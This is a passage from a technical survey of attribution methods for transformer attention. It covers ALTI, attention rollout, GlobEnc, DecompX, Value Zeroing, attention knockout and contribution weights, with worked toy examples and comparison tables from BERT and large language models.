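| Source 3 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Existing vector | | 0.81 | 0.85 |

When the residual connection adds (2, 1), source 2 again ranks above source 3. The output is then large enough that subtracting source 2 no longer overshoots zero, so the reversal in the head-only example came partly from leaving out the residual connection. When the residual connection adds (−2, 1) instead, source 2's score drops to zero because its contribution opposes what the position already holds, even though that contribution is still the head's longest and changes the target more than any other source's. The measure could therefore give no score to a head that overwrites old information while giving a positive score to one that repeats what is already there.

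ALTI clips the scores because it later treats them as shares, which must be non-negative and sum to one. Ferrando and colleagues tested other design choices but published no version without clipping, so their results don't show how often clipping hides something important in a trained model.

### From one layer to the whole network

A score for one layer links positions rather than words, because earlier layers have already mixed information from different words. Even a low mixing ratio compounds across layers. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers kept 81.2 per cent of a hidden state and none of what was lost returned by another route, about 8 per cent of the original would remain at the end. This calculation is crude because ratios of vector lengths are not true shares. The gradient-based estimate by Brunner and colleagues ended at a similar value, but it fell mostly in the first layer, so the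 agreement may be a coincidence.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to trace the mixture back to the input. Their attention rollout averages the attention weights over a layer's heads to get a matrix A, and then allows for the residual connection by mixing in the identity matrix I in equal parts:

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives each input token's share in each final state. With two layers, the share of input token k at position i is Σ_j Â²_ij Â¹_jk, where the superscripts are layer numbers. Each product is the weight of one path from k to i through position j, and the sum covers all such paths.

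Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that they trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded the change in the prediction. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the final layer's attention weights. They also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from input to output. Its correlation was 0.70, but it took much more computation. On a small pre-trained model fine-tuned for sentiment, both methods had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.14 with input gradients, barely above the 0.09 for the attention weights.

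Like the attention weights, rollout leaves out the value vectors. It also fixes the mixing ratio at one half, well above the measured 18.8 per cent. With this fixed ratio, the part of a state that the identity matrix alone preserves shrinks to 0.02 per cent over 12 layers.

ALTI uses the same multiplication but fills the matrices with its own scores c_ij, which already include the residual connection. For a classifier built on BERT, the final scores are the classification token's row of the product.

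### Removal tests on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa

Ferrando and colleagues compared the resulting rankings by deleting tokens and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Comprehensiveness is the average fall when the top-ranked tokens are deleted, over several cut-offs up to the top 50 per cent, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the average fall when only the top-ranked tokens remain, and lower is better.

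The table gives comprehensiveness on two sentiment datasets, SST-2 (short sentences) and IMDB (longer film reviews). DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. Integrated gradients is a widely used method that averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. GlobEnc is a norm-based method related to ALTI.

| | BERT, SST-2 | RoBERTa, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB | RoBERTa, IMDB | DistilBERT, IMDB |
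|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.152 | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.183 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.161 | 0.240 | 0.207 | 0.154 | 0.252 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.295 | 0.214 | 0.200 | 0.275 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.269 | 0.332 | 0.308 | 0.266 | 0.304 |

ALTI also did best on sufficiency in these six cases. For BERT on SST-2, keeping only the tokens ALTI ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.044, compared with 0.084 for integrated gradients and 0.270 for rollout. On Yelp reviews, Ferrando and colleagues give two different comprehensiveness values for ALTI on BERT, 0.255 and 0.221, but both are far above the next best score of 0.118.

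They also tested which of the two reasons for dropping the Euclidean norm mattered more. To isolate the effect of orientation, they computed the distance rule with Euclidean distances and compared it with plain vector lengths. On SST-2, comprehensiveness for BERT was 0.134 with lengths and 0.300 with Euclidean distances. Switching from Euclidean to Manhattan distances raised it only to 0.317. That switch helped RoBERTa more, raising comprehensiveness from 0.230 to 0.269. Most of the gain therefore comes from comparing each vector with the output, and less from protection against outlier dimensions.

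Deleting words produces odd sentences, and both the oddness and the missing information affect the model's output. But this problem affects every method in the comparison, so it is unlikely to explain a lead of this size.

### GlobEnc and the second normalisation

A BERT layer has a feed-forward block, another residual connection and a second layer normalisation after the attention block. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) included the second residual connection and normalisation but left out the feed-forward block's output, because its non-linear activation function does not split into a sum. They measured Euclidean lengths and multiplied the layer matrices as in rollout.

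Their reference was a gradient-based saliency score for each input token. These are the rank correlations for BERT on SST-2:

| Included in the measure | Correlation with saliency |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed residual (rollout) | −0.24 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 |
| Norms only | 0.44 |
| Norms, fixed residual | 0.48 |
| Norms, measured residual | 0.73 |
| Norms, residual, first normalisation | −0.21 |
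| Norms, residual, both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

Vector norms and a realistic residual both improve the measure considerably. The drop to −0.21 is more surprising, because it came from adding a real component of the model, the first normalisation. Modarressi and colleagues traced the drop to a few dimensions in which this normalisation has extreme learned scales. The second normalisation has opposite extremes in those dimensions, and they suspect that the two partly cancel. An analysis that stops halfway through the layer includes only the first.

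When Ferrando and colleagues added the second normalisation to ALTI, it made almost no difference. The two results are compatible if extreme dimensions dominate a Euclidean length but have less influence on an L1 distance, which was their second reason for changing the norm in ALTI. The collapse also means that the plain lengths in the ALTI comparison were a weak baseline, because they included only the first normalisation. GlobEnc is a fairer baseline, and its score of 0.174 for BERT on SST-2 is still well below the Euclidean distance rule's 0.300.

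Agreement with gradient saliency is weaker evidence than a token-removal test, because gradients only estimate importance. On SST-2, GlobEnc correlated strongly with saliency but did worse than the gradient methods when Ferrando and colleagues deleted tokens.

### What a single number loses between layers

Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI all reduce each vector to one number before moving on to the next layer. Even a well-chosen number discards information that may matter in the next layer.

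After the first layer, a position M could hold (3, 0) from its own word and (0, 1) from another word, B. B's share is then a quarter, whether measured by the vectors' lengths, 3 and 1, or by the distance rule. In the second layer, a head's matrices pass only the second entry of M's vector to a target, so the target receives (0, 1), all of it from B. Multiplying the scores still assigns three quarters of what came from M to M's own word and one quarter to B.

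The mistake arises because the scores are computed as if every later head took a proportional sample of everything mixed into M's state. Each head actually reads only a small part of a hidden state, so we should expect some heads to pass on one ingredient and ignore another.

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by writing each hidden state as a sum of vectors, one per input token, and passing each vector through the next layer separately. In the example, (3, 0) becomes (0, 0) and (0, 1) stays (0, 1), so B gets all the credit. The attention weights and normalisation scales stay fixed, as before.

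Dividing the feed-forward block's output among tokens requires an extra assumption. For each unit in the block, DecompX replaces the activation function f with a straight line through the origin whose slope is f(z)/z, where z is the unit's total input. The line gives the correct output at z, and each token's share of that output is its part of z times the slope. Suppose the unit turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If one token adds 3 and another adds −1, the total is 2, the slope is 1, and the tokens' shares are 3 and −1. If they add 1 and −3 instead, the total is −2, the output and slope are both zero, and both shares are zero, even though the second token's input is what made the output zero.

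*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Map* (2023) instead measures what the feed-forward block does to the mixture in each layer. It extends the norm-based measure to include this block, using integrated gradients for the non-linear part. Its experiments show that the block affects how much context a state reflects, even though it processes each position separately.

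DecompX also extends its decomposition through the classifier, giving each input token a positive or negative number for each class. The numbers for a class add up to the model's score for that class. The next table shows the average drop in the predicted class's probability when a mask token replaces the top-ranked tokens in BERT's input. MNLI and QNLI test reasoning about pairs of texts, and HateXplain is a hate-speech dataset.

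| | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward block | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX without classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

The full DecompX method wins by a wide margin on all four datasets, but carrying vectors through the layers explains only part of its lead. The best test of that step compares DecompX without its classifier to GlobEnc with the feed-forward block, since both finish by taking Euclidean lengths. Carrying vectors helps on three datasets and hurts on SST-2. Adding the classifier then raises the score on all four datasets and more than doubles it on SST-2.

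This result makes sense because masking a token that lowers the predicted class's probability raises that probability, so a ranking that mixes such tokens with supporting ones scores badly. DecompX can separate the two kinds of token because it keeps the direction of each vector until the classifier's weights determine which direction favours which class. Vector lengths and ALTI's shares can't separate them because they are never negative.

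### Versions for large language models

Ferrando and other researchers later extended ALTI into ALTI-Logit, which traces a language model's score for the next token. It splits that score exactly among the blocks, then uses ALTI's layer matrices to assign the attention part to input tokens. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, adapted it to Llama models, which use grouped-query attention and simpler normalisation. ALTI-Logit does not trace a feed-forward block's output further back, so that part of the score stays with the block even if its output depends on a word elsewhere in the text.

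*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) carries vectors through Llama and Qwen models much as DecompX does, but divides the feed-forward block differently. It splits each unit's output among the tokens using a softmax over their inputs to that unit. If two tokens have inputs of 3 and −1 and the output is 2, they receive about 1.96 and 0.04, whereas DecompX would give them 3 and −1. Both pairs add up to 2, so an exact sum does not guarantee a uniquely correct split once a non-linear function is involved.

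In Llama-2-13b-chat, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by rollout or several gradient methods. When only each method's top tokens remained, all the methods performed similarly, though the attention-based ones did slightly better.

Another experiment used DePass to find misleading words in a prompt. With false information in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered 3.3 per cent of one set of factual questions correctly. Hong and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect untruthful hidden states and traced its output back to input tokens. Masking the tokens responsible raised accuracy to 59.2 per cent, close to the 60.6 per cent the model reached without the false information. TACS, an earlier method that applies a probe to each token's own hidden state, reached 16.0 per cent. On multiple-choice questions from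 TruthfulQA, however, TACS did better with both Qwen models. The first result still shows a practical use for tracing, because a probe can classify the hidden state at one position as untruthful when the cause is a word at another, and masking the first position leaves that word in place.

### The loss of detail about heads

Whole-block measures don't show what each head contributed. T_i(x_j) sums the contributions of all the heads, so a layer of BERT-base yields one vector per pair of tokens instead of twelve. If one head copies a noun's number to a verb and another copies the noun's meaning, the measure shows both as a single link from noun to verb.

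Part of this loss is avoidable. With its scale fixed, the normalisation is linear, so an analyst can compute a separate transformed vector for each head. However, the heads' scores will not add up to the score of their combined vector. Suppose the target's output is (2, 1) and two heads add (0.4, 0) and (−0.4, 0) from the same source. Before scores are divided by their total, the distance rule gives the first head 0.4 and the second head 0, but it gives their combined vector 0. The residual connection does not belong to any head, so it needs its own entry.

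Aggregating across layers loses more detail. Abnar and Zuidema suggest a way to apply rollout to a single head, but it merges all the heads in the layers below. DecompX gives only each input token's contribution to each class, so its output doesn't show heads or intermediate positions. ALTI-Logit can provide scores per head, as Arras and colleagues note, and the later method Information Flow Routes applies ALTI's distance rule to each head separately.

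## Removing a token's value vector and measuring the change

The measures described so far all divide up a computation that the model has already carried out. A researcher can instead remove one token's value vector, rerun the rest of the layer and compare the new output with the original. Because the rerun includes the feed-forward block, this method, unlike DecompX and DePass, needs no rule for dividing that block's output among tokens.

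Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, turned this idea into a method called Value Zeroing. It scores how much target i draws on source j in one layer:

1. Run the model as usual and record the layer's output at position i, called z_i here.
2. Set the value vector of position j to zero in every head of that layer, and leave the queries, keys and attention weights as they were.
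3. Recompute the rest of the layer, with its residual connections, normalisations and feed-forward block, to get a new output z_i^(−j).
4. Take the cosine distance between the two outputs:

C_ij = 1 − cos(z_i, z_i^(−j))

One altered run gives the scores of every target for one source, so a text of n tokens needs n altered runs per layer. Deleting the whole hidden state of position j would be simpler, but it would also change the attention weights in every head, because the layer computes queries and keys from that state. The score would then mix the loss of j's information with the effect of the changed weights.

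Removing a value vector leaves the residual connection intact. A position's score for itself therefore covers only what the heads copy, not the vector that the residual connection carries forward. Kobayashi and colleagues had included that vector and concluded that BERT's layers mostly preserve their input. Mohebbi and colleagues object that the vector dominates such a comparison, although it already contains context from earlier layers.

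### Removal on the toy head

Without a residual connection, the toy head gives these scores:

| Source removed | Output that remains | Cosine distance | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 2 | (−0.14, 0.3) | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 3 | (0.26, 0) | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The sources rank in the same order as under the norm-based measure, whereas ALTI's distance rule put source 3 first. Source 1 scores close to zero because removing it lengthens the output vector but barely changes its direction.

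Cosine distance measures only changes in direction, which matters once the target already holds a vector. If it holds (2, 1), the scores for sources 1, 2 and 3 drop to 0.0003, 0.0039 and 0.0056, and source 3 now scores higher than source 2. Source 2's contribution is longer, but it lies closer to the direction of the total, so removing it turns the total less. A contribution that pointed exactly along the total would score zero at any length. This is less of a problem in BERT than the example suggests, because each layer ends with a normalisation that largely fixes the output's length. Mohebbi and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance and a distance based on rank correlation, and found the same pattern of scores.

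### Where removal and decomposition part

At the output of the attention block, removal gives nothing that the split did not already give. The two runs differ only in the terms that contain v_j, and every other term cancels when one output is subtracted from the other:

o_i − o_i^(−j) = Σ_h α_ij^h v_j^h W_O^h

The right-hand side is the sum of j's source contributions over the heads. If a researcher zeroes the value in a single head, the difference is exactly that head's source contribution. Zeroing v_j also removes any value bias, so the difference matches the version of the split that keeps the bias inside each source's vector.

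This agreement ends at the first normalisation. Suppose the toy target holds (2, 1), so that the total is (2.26, 1.3), and the layer then divides by the root mean square, 1.84. A decomposition with a fixed scale assigns source 2 a contribution of (0.4, 0) / 1.84, or about (0.22, 0). Removing source 2 before the normalisation lowers the divisor to 1.60 and changes the normalised vector from (1.23, 0.71) to (1.16, 0.81), a difference of about (0.07, −0.11). The second entry increases because the divisor is smaller, even though source 2 added nothing to that entry.

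The feed-forward block widens the gap. Suppose two sources each add 1 to the input of a small piece of the block. The table shows two functions that it might compute (the second takes a pair of ordinary units):

| Function | Both sources present | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input minus 1, or zero if that is negative | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The input, up to a maximum of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

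With the first function, each removal eliminates the entire output, so the two effects add up to twice the original output. With the second, neither removal changes the output, although it depends entirely on the two sources. In both cases, each source's decomposed contribution to the input is 1.

A decomposed contribution is a share of what the model computed with its original attention weights and scales. A causal effect is the difference between that computation and one in which the source token supplied nothing. The two are equal only if every operation between the source token and the point of measurement is linear. Value Zeroing measures a causal effect, but only up to the end of one layer. Later layers may amplify the measured change, compensate for it or not use it.

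### Sentences with a known cue

Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on sentences in which one word determines another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they masked "do" and had BERT choose between "do" and "does". The correct choice depends only on the cue word, "pictures". They drew 4,276 such examples from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical contrasts, and used half for fine-tuning and half for testing. BERT chose correctly 96 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 99 per cent after, so it must use the cue somewhere.

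They then computed how much of each measure's total score at the masked position went to the cue. Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share than the other measures of mixing did, across all layers. Attention weights did worse than random scores. Vector norms did much better than attention weights, but adding the residual connection and first normalisation made it look as if BERT hardly used the cue. Gradient-based scores favoured the cue only in early layers. RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two related models, gave similar results.

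This test probably favours measures that leave out the residual connection. A measure that includes it assigns much of the total to the masked position, which leaves less for the cue. The test also assumes that the cue's information is still at the cue's position. By the ninth layer, attention in earlier layers may have copied the plural from "pictures" to a neighbouring word, and a measure that correctly attributes the information to that word would score lower.

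Two further tests relied less on this assumption. In the first, Mohebbi and colleagues trained a classifier at each layer to predict singular or plural from the masked position, and checked whether it did better in the layers where a measure scored the cue higher. In the second, they blanked out each input word in turn and compared the fall in the correct answer's probability with the word's score over the whole network. The table gives rank correlations before and after fine-tuning, with DeepLift representing the gradient-based methods.

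| Measure | With the classifier's performance | With the effect of blanking out words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Norms, residual, first normalisation | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 / −0.12 | −0.01 / −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| DeepLift | −0.97 / −1.00 | 0.07 / 0.21 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

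Value Zeroing scores highest in both columns, but the first column is weak evidence. It compares only 12 layers, and the classifier improves steadily with depth, so any measure that scores the cue higher in later layers will correlate well. Plain norms do nearly as well as Value Zeroing. The first column also uses single-layer scores for GlobEnc and ALTI, although both methods are meant to combine scores across layers.

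The second column is a fairer comparison, and its best correlation is only 0.31. This may be partly because Mohebbi and colleagues combined the layers by multiplying the single-layer scores, as in attention rollout, which discards the direction of what each position passes on. Blanking out a word also changes the attention weights, which Value Zeroing deliberately holds fixed.

### Blocking attention

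*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) cuts the connection earlier, before the softmax. Its method, attention knockout, adds minus infinity to the score between a target and a source. The source's weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one.

In a single head this growth has a simple form. If c_j is the source contribution and α_j its attention weight, zeroing the value leaves o − c_j. Knockout divides every remaining weight by 1 − α_j, so it leaves (o − c_j) / (1 − α_j). The two results point the same way and differ only in length. On the toy head, the output moves by these distances:

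| Source | Attention weight | Change when the value is zero | Change when attention is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Geva and colleagues remark that zeroing values has effectively the same blocking effect as knockout. This is true for sources with small weights, such as source 3, but not for source 1. Knockout moves source 1 from last place to first because it passes that source's weight to the other sources. The two methods' results also stop pointing in the same direction once the layer adds the other heads and the residual connection, which knockout does not rescale.

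Attention sinks make this a practical concern. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels and found 60 per cent of the attention on sink tokens, under a broad definition that includes the first 64 positions and newlines. Spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the 64 most recent tokens degraded the model more than switching the head off, in both layers tested. Knockout instead redistributes weight in proportion to the existing weights, but the result suggests that a large effect from blocking a sink may come from the tokens the head attends to in its place.

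Geva and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by blocking words whose content the model needed. They gave the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last position to the subject, here "Beats Music", in a window of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 per cent. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation, here ownership, before it receives the answer from the subject.

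They blocked several layers at once because information can get past a block in one layer. The last position may have read the subject earlier, or another position may have read it and passed it on. A small effect shows only that the target did not need to read directly from the source in those layers, so the source may still have been essential.

### Swapping in a value from another prompt

Deleting a value vector removes everything the source token supplied, including information irrelevant to the question being studied. To test one property, a researcher can run a second prompt that differs in that property and copy the source token's value vector from that run into the original. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, applied both methods to short biographies in which several words reveal a person's gender. In one, a man's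 name, "actor" and "He" all come before a final "his".

For value patching, they wrote a second version of each text with a woman's name, "actress" and "She". They ran the model on the original text, replaced one token's value vector in one layer with its counterpart from the second version, and recorded how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. They replaced only the value vector to keep the original text's attention weights, because copying a whole hidden state would also have brought in the other text's attention pattern.

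Value Zeroing and value patching both showed that BERT relied mainly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. The exception was GPT-2 on texts with only two cues, a first name and a surname. Value Zeroing gave later cues larger scores, but patching the first name affected the prediction more than patching the surname. Amirzadeh and colleagues point out that a surname doesn't indicate gender unless the model has memorised the person. But a surname can supply other information, which Value Zeroing also measures.

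A swapped value removes a true cue and adds evidence for the wrong answer, and both lower the probability of the right answer. The false evidence can have the larger effect. Oskin found that, for passages far back in a long text, a wrong value is worse for the model than no value. A value-patching score therefore does not measure how much information the original token supplied.

| Method | What changes | Question it answers |
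|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | The source supplies nothing, and the weights stay the same | How much does this layer's output depend on what the source supplied? |
| Attention knockout | The target cannot read the source, and other weights grow | Does the target need to read directly from the source in these layers? |
| Value patching | The source supplies its value from another prompt | Does the property that differs between the prompts affect the prediction through this source? |

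### Vectors the model never meets

An ordinary token's value vector is never exactly zero, so setting it to zero puts the model in a state it was not trained on. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied this risk for interventions in general in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They prove with a simple case that even mixing two natural states can give an unnatural one. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at the top gives a point at distance r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc.

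Grant and colleagues also measured three widely used interventions, though not Value Zeroing, and found that all of them moved hidden states away from the model's natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, for instance because the next weight matrix maps it to zero. But it may activate a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. The output can then change as the researcher predicted even though the model normally works in another way. They stress that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to support.

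With Value Zeroing, the risk of giving the model an unusual head output should grow with the attention weight. Zeroing a source with 2 per cent of the weight leaves a sum much like those the model usually produces. Zeroing one with 90 per cent leaves the head with almost no output, which is common when a head attends to a sink but rare when the context contains something for it to copy. Knockout keeps the head's output an average of real value vectors, but it can make a head that was contributing almost nothing contribute at full strength. Patching uses a real value vector with attention weights that the model computed for a different word. Since the three methods fail in different ways, a result that holds under at least two of them is more credible than a large effect from one.

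### Several heads at once

Value Zeroing zeroes a token's value vector in every head, so it cannot show which heads carried the information. Heads can be tested one at a time, but two recent studies show that their separate effects need not add up to the joint effect.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama-2-7B assembles a word from fragments. They split words that the model normally receives as one token and used the hidden state for the whole word as a reference. When they split "poor" into "po" and "or", the state at "or" in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the reference. When they split "error" into "err" and "or", the similarity was only 0.48. Both words end in the same fragment, so any difference at that position must come from the first fragment through attention.

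They then copied the attention block's output at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed one. In the model's second layer, this moved the state 53 per cent of the way towards the word from the successful run, on average over 6,409 pairs. Almost all of the effect came from the value vectors at the first fragment, while copying queries, keys or attention patterns changed very little. As a control, they made the same change in ordinary two-word sequences, which have no fragments to assemble. This closed 6.2 per cent of the gap, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words on the same scale.

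Three heads were responsible for most of this. Copying one alone closed 17 per cent of the gap, and copying the other two together closed 7 per cent. Copying all three closed 39 per cent, more than the 24 per cent expected from adding the separate results. The heads are in the same layer, so none receives another's output, and their contributions add up in the residual stream. The extra 15 points must arise afterwards, from how later components process the sum or from the cosine scale itself. The function above that needs both of its inputs shows the same pattern, since supplying only one has no effect.

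Busigin and Pinter also compared words that share their first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo". The attention outputs at the last fragment had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, yet the model assembled one word well and the other badly. Copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward block's output closed 53 per cent. The effect of nearly identical contributions therefore depended on what the feed-forward block combined them with, so a measure of the contribution alone could not have predicted which word the model would assemble well.

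Removal can also make a group of heads look less important than it is. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. To block the image in one head, they replaced the keys and values of its image tokens with averages over 100 other photographs, because zeros might push the model into unnatural states. In 80 per cent of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the difference in the answer's score. The prompt gave no hint of the object, so the image clearly mattered. Kim and colleagues suggest that other heads compensate for a missing one, as in the function above, which needs only one of its two inputs.

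They therefore blocked a random 75 per cent of the heads, repeated this 10,000 times for each photograph, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the answer's score from which heads were left intact. The fit was good in all ten models, with an average correlation above 0.88 between predicted and actual scores. Choosing heads by their regression coefficients recovered 80 per cent of the score with fewer heads than choosing them by attention weight or by single removals. Bringing the score below 20 per cent meant removing many more heads than were needed to recover 80 per cent of it, which fits the idea that the models have spare routes. A head's coefficient did not correlate significantly with how much the head attended to the image.

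A coefficient from this regression is a head's average effect when most other heads are missing, which can differ greatly from its effect in the intact model. The intervention changes keys as well as values, so some of the effect may come from shifted attention. The method also takes about 0.8 hours per photograph on a graphics processor, whereas the split gives every head's contribution from a single run.

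## Weight, length and direction in large language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose a measure that combines a contribution's length with its direction and needs only a single run of the model. They project each source contribution onto the output it helps to form, and divide by the output's squared length. If ṽ_j is the projected value vector of source j, its contribution weight at target i is

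c_ij = ⟨o_i, α_ij ṽ_j⟩ / ‖o_i‖²

where the angle brackets stand for a dot product. The contribution weights at one target always sum to one, because a dot product distributes over a sum:

Σ_j c_ij = ⟨o_i, Σ_j α_ij ṽ_j⟩ / ‖o_i‖² = ⟨o_i, o_i⟩ / ‖o_i‖² = 1

A dot product is also the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the contribution weight splits into three factors:

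c_ij = α_ij × (‖ṽ_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, ṽ_j)

These are the attention weight, the relative length and the alignment with the output. The toy head's output is (0.26, 0.3), which has a length of 0.397, and its sources score as follows:

| Source | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | −0.65 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5.04 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
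| 3 | 0.1 | 7.56 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

Source 1 has a negative weight because its contribution points partly in the opposite direction to the output. If an analyst subtracts one contribution and leaves the attention weights unchanged, the part of the output along its original direction becomes 1 − c_ij times its former size. Removing source 1 makes that part 1.23 times as large. The weights don't measure any change at right angles to the original output.

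Contribution weights account for the cancellation that distorts the norm-based measure. For example, the contributions (0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0.1) get weights of 0, 0 and 1. The weights also keep the sign that ALTI's clipping discards, and they do not change when the residual stream is rotated. However, they are hard to interpret as shares when the output vector is very short. The contributions (0.5, 0) and (−0.4, 0) add up to an output of (0.1, 0) and get weights of 5 and −4.

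### One head or the whole layer

The formula can use the output of a single head or of the whole attention block. With a single head's output, the weights sum to one within each head, so a head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream looks as important as one that adds a lot. With the block's output, the weights sum to one across all heads and sources, so a weak head gets a small total.

The sign of a source's contribution can depend on whether it is measured against the head's output or the block's. Suppose a second head adds (−1.26, 0.7) to the toy target, so that the block's output is (−1, 1). Measured against that output, the toy head's three sources contribute 0.07, −0.20 and 0.15, and the second head contributes the remaining 0.98. Source 1's contribution is negative against its own head's output but positive against the block's, and source 2's is the reverse.

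Neither version includes the residual connection, so both describe shares only of what attention adds to a position.

### Removal tests on four models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the version across heads on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. Within each head, they scored a token by its average contribution to its own position and all later ones. They then zeroed the projected value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens, working up through the layers so that each change affected the layers above.

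They measured the damage as a change in perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probabilities to the words that actually come next. If a ranking is good, perplexity should rise steeply when the top tokens go and hardly at all when the bottom ones do. They compared four scores:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | α |
| Norm-based measure | α‖ṽ‖ |
| Norm-based measure relative to the block's output | α‖ṽ‖ / ‖o‖ |
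| Size of the contribution weight | \|c\| |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the contribution weight did best in all four models at every removal rate. Attention weights did worst, and the two norm-based scores came in between. With Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone also removed low-ranked tokens during MMLU, BoolQ, Winogrande and Lambada, which test knowledge, reading and word prediction. The model kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates when they ranked tokens by contribution weight.

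Adding direction improved the ranking more than any other step, while dividing by the output's length helped only slightly. At a given target, every head and source has the same divisor, so the division cannot reorder them. It only changes how much each target counts in a token's average. The slight gain therefore doesn't support Cunningham and Muça Cirone's interpretation that each head's influence on the layer matters.

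The appendix reports some exceptions. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the order was the same except in DeepSeek-7B, where attention weights behaved differently at first when the top tokens were removed. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also ranked tokens across all layers at once instead of within each layer. This made the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B erratic and narrowed the lead of contribution weights, which still did best in most conditions.

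### What the removal tests leave out

In their main tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not remove attention sinks, which they identified as tokens whose cosine similarity with the start-of-text token exceeded 0.95. They argue that deleting sinks would confound a test of meaningful content. When they did allow sinks to be removed, the models collapsed at once if the tokens with the highest attention weights were deleted, but declined more smoothly when tokens were ranked by contribution weight instead.

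They count this in favour of contribution weights, because attention had picked out tokens with no meaning. Yet in the main test a steeper rise in perplexity indicated a better ranking, and by that standard attention did better here. The two readings differ because a sink matters little if importance means carrying content from the text, but a great deal if it means being needed for the model to work. Removing low-ranked tokens raises the same problem. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, which most of the measures rank low, and its predictions deteriorated early when these were removed.

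The tests also used absolute values, so a token that strongly opposes the output ranks as high as one that strongly supports it. The results therefore support using the size of the projection as a guide to importance, but they provide little evidence about its sign, the measure's most distinctive feature. In the toy head, the absolute values are 0.23, 0.66 and 0.57, which rank the tokens in the same order as the norms do.

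The comparison did not include ALTI, Value Zeroing or any gradient method. ALTI's results on BERT had already shown that comparing a vector with the output works better than measuring its length. The new tests extend that finding to much larger models, but they don't show whether projection uses direction better than distance does.

A more basic limit is that a contribution can align with a layer's output without being relevant to the answer. If later layers use only the first axis of the toy head's output, source 3 has no effect on the prediction, although its contribution weight is 0.57. Cunningham and Muça Cirone themselves found that most tokens' value vectors share a common direction, so part of a token's weight can come from a component that almost any other token would have added.

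### Which factor matters for which token

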